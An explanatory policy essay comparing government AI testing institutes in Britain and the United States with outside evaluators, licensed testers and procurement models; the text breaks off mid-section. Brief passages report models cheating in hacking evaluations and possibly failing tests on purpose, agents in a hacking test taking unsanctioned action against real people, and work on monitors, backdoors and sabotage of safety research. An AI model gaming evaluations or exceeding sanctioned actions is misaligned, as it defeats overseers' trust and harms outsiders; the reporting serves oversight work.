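# Government AI institutes: testing models in-house or paying outside evaluators

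## What government AI institutes and outside evaluators do

Before a company releases a new AI model, a government may want to know how dangerous it is, for example whether it could help someone break into a bank's network or make a virus. The government can employ its own testers, pay a nonprofit, university or company to do the testing, or leave the developer (the company that built the model) to hire a tester the government has approved. Britain has more than a hundred technical staff in a government department for this work and for research on AI risk. The United States has a far smaller government team, and several American states have begun to write laws for private testers.

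### The three steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine high-risk industries check their products and companies, and splits every check into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence, and judging it. The paper calls these checks "audits", a wider term that also covers a company's management and security, but the same steps apply to testing a model.

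The worked example is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developing one means choosing or writing the questions and packaging them as software. This requires expertise in the model, in testing and, if the concern is biological weapons, in biology. Collecting the evidence means running the model on the questions, which can take a lot of engineering work because somebody has to format the data and connect the testing software to the model. Judging the evidence means reading the scores, deciding whether more tests or changes to the model are needed, and writing the report.

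No single body has to do all of this. Stein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of tester: public bodies, private firms appointed by a public body, private firms chosen by the company under test, and the company's own staff. A public body typically has legal mandates and can see secret information, but it cannot quickly move money and people around. A firm that the company picks can grow fast, but it has a motive to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. The company's own staff know the product best and have the most to lose from a bad result. Stein and colleagues took these idealised types from earlier writing on auditing, and they did not measure whether one kind of tester catches more problems than another.

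Their industries show how differently governments divide the steps. In civil aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect the evidence and judge it, and the government only checks the auditors. So a government choosing between testing in-house and paying outsiders may have three decisions to make, one for each step. A ministry could write a test, hire a firm to run it and judge the results itself. It could also take a ready-made test from a nonprofit and run it on government computers.

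### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The British government announced it in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. By its own account, AISI tests leading models before their public release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, does its own research, and funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. Besides weapons, its staff study how much models help with hacking and whether developers' safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests, prevent misuse. They also study whether models behave as their makers intend, whether models could copy themselves or do AI research without human help, and how they might sway people's views. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. Safety nonprofits around the world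 have adopted AISI's tools, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), so some outside testing already uses software written by a government team.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed, and its new name is the title of the NIST web page that describes its current remit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nearly everything written about it so far uses the older name. CAISI is the main point of contact between the AI industry and the US government. It writes testing guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may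 threaten national security, giving priority to hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

The rest of the American remit has no close British parallel. CAISI's job is to compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology. It recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI didn't need permission because Z.ai published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with enough computers can run it.

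The developers of the leading American models, by contrast, keep the weights private, so a government can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. CAISI's first agreements for this testing, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson described the older agreements as "ongoing", with updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

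NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure everything a model is able to do, including tasks the safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

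This work depends on companies' consent, so building an excellent testing team does not guarantee a government any models to test. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts the lack of regulatory powers among the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese institutes. In 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its early access to the most advanced models had come under threat.

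The two institutes differ greatly in size. The British figures below come from DSIT's research budget plan (2025) and its annual report for 2025–26. The American budget comes from Garance Burke's Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year to 2029–30, in the plans of DSIT | $10 million, according to ABC News |
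| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT | Around a dozen in October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues |
| Testing so far | More than 30 models, according to DSIT | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST |

Burke puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. CAISI still receives the $10 million that Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024–25, despite two years of rapid progress in AI and three new agreements with developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026. If the Treasury spreads that sum over the four years of the DSIT plan, AISI's yearly budget will rise by half, to about £90 million.

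The American headcount is the least reliable number in the table because it is two years old, and a reliable newer one is hard to find. Burke calls the division "tiny" and reports departures, so a large expansion seems unlikely, though a modest one is possible. The testing totals are not directly comparable because DSIT counts models and NIST counts evaluations, and one model can go through several evaluations. The totals are similar even though one centre has an eighth of the other's money, but that is very little evidence of how thoroughly either institute tested.

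### The outside evaluators

An outside evaluator is a nonprofit, university or company, independent of government and of the model's developer, that tests models. The best known are these:

- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can finish without help. Donors fund it, and it has declined payment from developers for its evaluations.
- Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception, for instance models that hide what they are doing or behave better when they suspect a test. It started on philanthropic grants.
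- SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tests whether models know things that would help someone make a biological weapon. It too lives mainly on philanthropic grants.
- Irregular, a security company that went by the name Pattern Labs until 2025, tests hacking skills. Its money comes from venture investors, who put in $80 million by September 2025, and from customers that include the big developers.
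- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds openly available tools for examining how models behave, with money from donors.
- Scale AI sells training data and tests to developers. Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of the company in 2025, so Scale AI fits the definition above only when it tests other companies' models.

In 2025 Scale AI had more than a thousand employees, while each of the other five had a staff in the tens.

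At present these groups mostly work on terms that developers set. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual arrangements. In the first, a developer gives an evaluator access without commissioning the work, but can still restrict what the evaluator reports. In the second, the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation, which creates a conflict of interest. Evaluators complain of missing details about the models and very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access like that of employees. According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions soon arose over what those evaluators could publish.

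Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about contracts in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a developer grants access to private information, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. People who work for evaluators helped write both papers. They know the problem first-hand and would also gain from a bigger market for independent testing.

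### Four arrangements

A government that does not want to rely on tests the developer arranged has four main options, which differ in who carries out each of the three steps and who pays.

A state team consists of government employees, or people on loan to the government, who design, run and judge the evaluation at taxpayers' expense. AISI's testing of unreleased models is the leading example.

Joint work with contractors keeps some of that inside government and outsources the rest. Officials might design the test and judge the results while a firm supplies specialists or does the engineering. CAISI's remit allows for this, since it covers agreements with evaluators as well as developers. For the most demanding tests, Stein and colleagues suggest a mixed team of officials, government-appointed experts, and senior people from the developer. Including the developer may weaken the team's independence,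 but nobody else knows the model as well.

Grants give the government much less control, because the independent group that receives the money chooses its methods and draws its own conclusions within the terms of the grant. AISI makes grants of this general kind, though it presents them as funding for research into solutions, not as a way to get particular models tested. A grant also does not include access to a model, so the group must still persuade a developer to provide access or else test the public version. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products.

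In the fourth arrangement, industry pays for testing by licensed private testers. American lawmakers usually call such a tester an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The government licenses or designates the IVOs and decides what counts as passing, and their staff check AI systems against those criteria. If each company paid its own tester, the old conflict of interest would return, so Kalkar and colleagues want a common fund to pay the testers.

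Parts of this arrangement are already law. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use them. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, which requires large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not specify who approves them. Connecticut is trying a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit.

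The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by testers licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June would give the licensing mainly to CAISI. Judging a private tester's methods takes much the same expertise as testing a model, so a government that left every evaluation to private firms would still need some capable testers of its own.

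## The case for government testing teams

AISI's leaders, and the ministers they answer to, want officials to test the most capable models themselves before release, rather than only vet private testers. They argue that a government body has no commercial tie to the developer, that it can combine test results with secret knowledge of threats, and that ministers can get advice directly from the people who ran the test. Scholars of government contracting add that a government that cannot test may be unable to tell good outside work from bad.

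### Independence, threat knowledge and advice

The fullest statement of the British position is the AI Security Institute's October 2024 blog post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In it, the institute wrote that independent testers earn trust because they have no conflict of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A developer that commissions a test chooses which risks it covers. An evaluator hired to look for hacking skills will not report on biological weapons, and the developer can then truthfully announce that an outside tester found nothing alarming.

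However, AISI says any independent tester, including a nonprofit, provides this benefit. Independence is an argument for a government team only if officials are more independent than the alternatives. At present they probably are, because some outside evaluators take developers' money, whereas no developer can cut AISI's budget. But AISI needs developers' goodwill for access just as outsiders do, and the government wants other things from the industry. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director, lists closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere among the institute's successes. That work was part of broader agreements between those companies and the British government. A harsh finding could annoy a company that ministers are courting.

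The one benefit that AISI attributes only to state testers is the ability to use national security information in a test. A model's score means little until somebody works out who would misuse the ability and what those people lack now. A model that supplies the know-how for a weapon is far more dangerous if a terrorist group already has the materials than if nobody can get them. Intelligence agencies may know which is the case, but a private laboratory usually won't. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this improves the tests, because AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, a policy it announced in its first months (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

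When the UK government founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI), it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, wrote as AISI's director and chief technology officer that test results give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". A minister who employs the testers can also ask them about things a written report leaves out, such as which tests they had no time for, while a contractor may have signed an agreement that bars it from answering.

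Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, made the same case to MPs in July 2026. He said that Britain alone has this depth of understanding "in the public sector with democratic accountability", and that AISI passes what it learns to the security agencies so that they can protect vital infrastructure (Business and Trade Committee transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). It is less clear what else ministers can do with the advice. When the MP Charlie Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop a model from being released, Narayan agreed and said that the country had to prepare for dangerous models instead. So for now, direct advice mostly helps the government warn people and strengthen defences.

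### The smart buyer

Donald Kettl, a scholar of public policy, has long argued that a government hiring contractors must be a "smart buyer". Kettl (2016), in *Contracting Fairness*, told a congressional subcommittee that this involves specifying clearly what to buy, choosing good suppliers, and checking that the government got what it paid for. Kettl supports contracting but warns that "being a smart buyer requires smart employees", and that an agency that relies too heavily on contractors for a long-term mission may lose the ability to carry out that mission itself.

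One of Kettl's examples is uncomfortably close to AI testing. The US government hired a company, U.S. Investigative Services, to run background checks on its employees, and part of the payment depended on how many security clearances the company approved. Investigators later found that some of its staff had falsified records and that the company had certified unfinished checks as complete. It had cleared Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The buyer of a background check or an AI evaluation receives a report, and may not be able to tell from it whether the work was done carefully.

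*Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1994) found that government rarely buys in truly competitive markets, where careless suppliers would normally lose business, and has often been a poor judge of what it bought. The small market for AI evaluators is hardly competitive either.

Kelman's *Remaking Federal Procurement* builds on Kettl's argument but reaches a different conclusion about staff. It says that a buyer "need not know how to produce the products or services in question", but does need skill in setting requirements, picking suppliers and managing the contract. This is plausible for Kelman's examples, which include computers and job training, because users soon notice when a computer doesn't work. When an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a model, though, nobody notices, at least until someone misuses it.

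The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, shows how easily a government buying evaluations could misjudge a model. AISI gave models two allowances of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could finish hacking tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours, with an 80% chance of success. With 50 million tokens, the figure was 14 hours. A ministry that didn't know to ask about the allowance could accept the lower figure from an honest contractor and underestimate sevenfold the length of task the model could complete.

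So Kelman's rule probably fails for the last of Kettl's steps, checking the work. That justifies a government team good enough to rerun some of a contractor's tests, which could be much smaller than a team that does all the testing. The two roles may be hard to separate in practice, because people learn to judge tests by running them. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to build their expertise by auditing advanced AI themselves, and to review the audits others carry out.

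Their estimate of the staff required is the strongest argument for a bigger CAISI. Based on the size of regulators in nuclear safety and the life sciences, they suggest that the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees. CAISI had about a dozen in 2024. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and it covers audits of companies' management and security as well as tests of models. But even if it is five times too high, CAISI would have to grow several times over.

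### How AISI runs a test

AISI's October 2024 post is also the best public description of how an in-house test works. Staff can't test every model, so they first pick those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, which they estimate partly from the computing power used in training. AISI concedes that this could miss other risky systems.

The next step is risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which an ability could lead to harm. The risk model shapes the test. If the concern is inexperienced attackers, the prompts should read as if such people wrote them, and testers may take them from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so staff design safer substitute tasks and ask specialists whether they are realistic. AISI aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

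The team does as much as possible before the model arrives, including writing and reviewing the experiments and drafting the report, with the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. It can't finish elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, in advance. Testers refine their prompts, give the model tools, train it further on the subject, and try to break its safeguards. They practise on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because otherwise they would overestimate its ability.

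Testing then proceeds in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. AISI described this approach as its ideal, which it was still working toward in 2024.

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated question sets and tasks across many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | Elicitation by hand, new methods of attack, some probing by specialists | 1–2 weeks |
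| 3. Elevated | Full expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

A human uplift study compares people who use an AI model with people who have only existing tools. In one study described in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who used only the internet. Such studies take too long to run for every risk, so AISI uses them to help judge which automated scores should cause concern.

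Another AI model marks most automated tests, using a guide written by specialists, and AISI checks its marks against those of human experts. Raw scores are hard to interpret, so testers compare them with people's scores on the same questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model that gets half the answers right has scored higher than they did.

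AISI gives the results to the developer before release, aiming to leave time to fix problems, and publishes a selection. Ilott and Leung insist that the results are not safety certificates and that AISI never endorses a model as safe.

The three tiers would take a month or more if run one after another, and developers don't always allow that long. Maynard told Narayan that a compressed testing window had left AISI with only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

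AISI also needs deep access, so it asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and for regular conversations with the developer's own testers. Government teams seem to get more access than outside evaluators, most of whom see only what the public sees. Brundage and colleagues report that a few collaborations with government institutes have included deeper access, for instance to models' written reasoning and companies' internal documents.

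Narayan told MPs that AISI's access came "as a result of capability, not statute". AISI's leaders once wanted a legal basis as well. In 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed government plans to provide one as a critical step towards the power and independence the institute needed. Events since July support their view. In September 2026 Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through an American review first. By then Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

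### What has changed since 2024

The largest change to AISI's method is that it now tests leading models with several token allowances per task instead of one fixed allowance. It uses very large allowances for the hardest tasks, because models run out of tokens first on the longest ones. One simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI is also looking for ways to predict the results of runs with large allowances from runs with small ones.

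Testers have also become more suspicious of scores. In 2024 AISI mentioned a future worry that AI systems might deliberately fail a test. By July 2026 it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Staff therefore read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, alongside the pass rates.

The tests now cover what models tend to do as well as what they can do. AISI checks whether models would sabotage safety research, and attacks the monitoring systems that developers use on their own AI. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's routine hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened its security.

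### Tools for other testers

A state team can also give its work away, as AISI has done with its testing software, Inspect, since May 2024. AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect and more than 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion collection, which AISI began with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Apollo Research dropped its own system after a three-month trial, saying that Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on Inspect.

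Later releases cover other parts of the job. The Inspect sandboxing tools keep an AI agent in a sealed environment while testers watch it, and AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt them, according to a 2025 AISI post. ControlArena is for experiments on restraining AI systems that might misbehave, and Transect helps people follow long transcripts. The playbook covers less visible tasks, such as running untrusted code safely and tracking spending, which most new testing groups have to work out for themselves.

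These tools are close to a public good. Every evaluator benefits from them, but a company that paid for them would have good reason to keep them from competitors. This is a strong argument for public funding but a weaker one for hiring public employees, since a government could also pay a nonprofit to write free software. Still, AISI built Inspect for its own daily testing, which is probably why other testers find it useful.

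### One team, one employer

Brundage and colleagues, who object to making governments the main testers, point out that AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. They argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise and to match the pace of the private sector, and that a government monopoly would concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution.

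AISI may also be hard to copy. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that it succeeded through early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. Few governments can count on all four. Bradley also doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. In the CEPA article, Marta Granados Hernández adds that different risks require different expertise, which is why specialists such as METR and Apollo Research exist.

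A single team can also build one mistaken assumption into everything it measures. Using an allowance of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. When it raised the allowance to 50 million, the trend for the past year's models became about 60% steeper. AISI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it had outside help, and its first published evidence on the problem, in early 2026, came from joint work with the security company Irregular. Shared software makes mistakes harder to catch, because an error in Inspect could mislead both AISI and the nonprofits that might otherwise have noticed it.

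A single employer can change what its testers study. In February 2024 AISI published a test of whether models gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' wealth. One model recommended diplomacy to a teenager who liked French and history 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. After the institute changed its name in 2025, Beaumont described its remit as clearer and more focused, and the list of test areas in that December's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not mention bias. University researchers can still study bias using public models, but if a future minister lost interest in testing unreleased models for biological weapons knowledge, outsiders would find it much harder to take over that work.

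## The case for paying outside evaluators

If a dozen groups test AI models, one group's mistake does less damage, and no single minister can end the work. So some researchers and campaigners want governments to pay outside evaluators, or to make developers pay them. Brundage and colleagues, for example, call for a field of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outsiders could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company reviewing itself, and could bring more varied expertise. But the same is true of a government team, so the case for outsiders has to rest on things that one government team can't provide.

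### Several teams instead of one

Most bad evaluations are probably honest mistakes, and a second team with different habits has a good chance of catching them, as in AISI's work with Irregular on token allowances. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) checked existing biology tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many of the tasks no longer gave useful information about models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. A government that looked only at the uninformative tasks could have concluded that models had stopped improving.

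Findings are also more convincing when separate teams agree. Scale AI ran a study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Novices with a language model consistently beat novices with only internet search, as in AISI's virus-recovery study. On several benchmarks, the novices with a model also beat trained experts. Because the two studies used different tasks, together they are better evidence than either one alone.

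Repeating a test costs money and rarely brings much credit. Paying more groups won't produce replication if every group uses its money to write a new test. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of an evaluation fund for replication and retesting, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto that work. A government could write the same condition into its own contracts.

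Supporters also point out that specialists already exist, so a buyer can hire a different group for each risk instead of building every speciality from nothing. Kalkar and colleagues would license testers only for particular kinds of work, and let several firms form a consortium with one accountable for the result. But they describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, and it overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. If several governments and half a dozen companies all try to hire the same few hundred people, bigger budgets may mostly raise prices for a few years.

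The last argument is that government testers are exposed to political pressure. CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and a government with no other testers would have nobody to compare them with. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues more broadly that neutral testing by American agencies is becoming harder. The paper, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, attributes this to recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that judges defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. This is a good reason to divide testing among several organizations, but doing so doesn't remove the problem, because a president who can pressure testers can also pressure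 whoever licenses them.

### What governments buy now

DualChem, published in October 2026, is the first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI. It covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government specialists then advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Scale AI ran more than 30 models on the questions and published the findings under its own name.

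*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models got about 50% of the answers right on average, and the best got about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and 48% with one, roughly the same as an average model alone. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale AI, told FedScoop that the team had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

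A minister can't tell from DualChem's results how likely a chemical attack is. A correct answer to an ambiguous question is a small part of what an attacker needs, and judging the rest requires intelligence about who the attackers are. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. DualChem therefore fits the split that Stein and colleagues describe, in which the firm develops the test and collects the evidence, and officials judge it.

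DualChem is a poor example of paying outsiders, however, because CAISI and Scale AI worked under a cooperative research agreement. American law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and premises to such an agreement, but not give its partner money. CAISI got a test in a field of its choosing almost free. In return it accepted Scale AI's pace, and the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the two signed in February 2025. It also accepted a partner with commercial interests. Fenkell said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, which is a sales pitch as well as an offer of help, and Meta owns part of the company. Scale AI does keep the questions out of circulation so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes the test hard for anyone else to check.

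AISI does fund outsiders, in several ways. The oldest is the research grant, for which researchers propose projects and AISI chooses among them. AISI invited bids of up to £200,000 in October 2024 and announced 20 awards the following April. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, has £27 million, including money from partners, and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026.

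In November 2024 AISI also offered outsiders a bounty for writing new evaluations of dangerous abilities or building better agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. This is much closer to buying a test, because the outsider supplies the task or the software and AISI keeps control of the testing. AISI has also paid for studies, including one in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI researchers how soon AI might automate their work and how an evaluator could measure progress towards that.

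Grants like these may be the best way to build a field, because they pay people to learn before anyone needs results from them. But most of AISI's grant money has gone to research on defences, and the number of grants measures spending. A better measure of the field's growth would be the number of groups that can competently test an unreleased model now but could not in 2023. AISI would help supporters of outside testing by publishing that number.

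The European Commission has come closest to plain purchasing. In 2025 its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, invited bids for work worth €9.08 million under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. It divided the work into six lots:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- hacking
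- harmful manipulation
- wider social harms
- software for testing AI agents

For each of the first five, the contractor runs workshops on how the harm could occur, builds evaluation tools, writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and monitors the risk over time. The Commission's standard service contracts give the EU ownership of what a contractor produces. The AI Office therefore chooses the risks, picks and pays the testers, and keeps the results, while the contractors do most of the technical work.

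The sum is small, about an eighth of what AISI planned to spend in 2025–26 alone. But the EU's contractors have legal backing for access to models, which AISI lacks. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under the EU's code of practice, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" also need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Without such a law, a government may pay for outside testing and find that the testers can't get access to the models.

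### Licensed testers and industry money

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a clearinghouse assign auditors to AI companies, instead of the companies choosing their own. Congress would create the clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from the companies that opt in. The government would oversee the auditors but would not run the tests or pay for them with taxes.

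The scheme's weak point is that joining is voluntary. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and those that join may be the ones with least to hide. The scheme would need some reward for joining, such as government contracts or protection in court, or a law that made the fee compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee. Under their proposal, testers would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and a committee would compare prices only among the bids that are good enough. The company could object to its tester over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Testers would be paid for finishing stages of the work, and would earn no more for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures.

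American lawmakers have adopted the licensing idea more readily than the assignment idea. The table draws on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law or bill | Must developers undergo testing? | What government does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | No | Its Government Operations Agency designates testers. A companion law, AB 1405, makes AI auditors register by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers | Requires the audit and sets conditions for auditors, but names nobody to approve them |
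| Great American AI Act, draft | Yes, twice a year | CAISI licenses most testers |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced | Yes, twice a year, for the largest developers | The Commerce Department licenses testers, and CAISI develops evaluation frameworks and standards |

Kalkar and colleagues list no common fund in any of the four. Unless lawmakers add one, developers will probably keep choosing and paying their own testers, with a licence as the only safeguard. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

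Licensing testers is also difficult. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that licenses testers should never run evaluations, because of the conflict of interest. The Great American AI Act would make CAISI the main licensor, and CAISI already runs evaluations. If Congress followed their advice, it would have to set up a second body or stop CAISI from testing. But a licensor that never tests may stop being Kettl's smart buyer. That is probably the worse danger, and the best compromise would be a separate testing team that shares its methods with the licensor. The draft act also protects testers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Testers would have less reason to be careful if nobody could sue them for carelessness, so the licensor would have to catch more careless work.

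For now the White House relies on voluntary promises. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because each company does the hiring, the government has hardly any work to do.

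### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from Indian factories. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. They left about half of them under the old system. For the other 233 they made several changes at once:

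- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff went back and repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter. The re-checks put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the re-checks or the pay.

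AI evaluators paid by developers face the same conflict of interest as pollution auditors paid by the factories they inspect, and the money very likely has some effect on their work. But repeating a test is a less reliable way to check an AI evaluator. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same reading, and the law sets a limit on what is allowed. A model's score depends on how hard the tester works to draw out its abilities, so if a second team gets a higher score, the first may have been lazy, short of computing power, or less skilled. A regulator could therefore punish an honest tester by mistake.

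Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could all do the same job, but AI has only a handful of leading developers and perhaps one or two strong evaluators for each type of risk. Random assignment would therefore often send a hacking specialist to judge biology. Payment from a common pool would work in a small field. Re-checks would too, provided that somebody competent does them and investigates any gap between two scores. A government testing team could do the re-checks.

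### Evaluators inside the companies

Critics of outside testing often say that outsiders don't get deep enough access to models. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels, auditors need more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels were not yet feasible.

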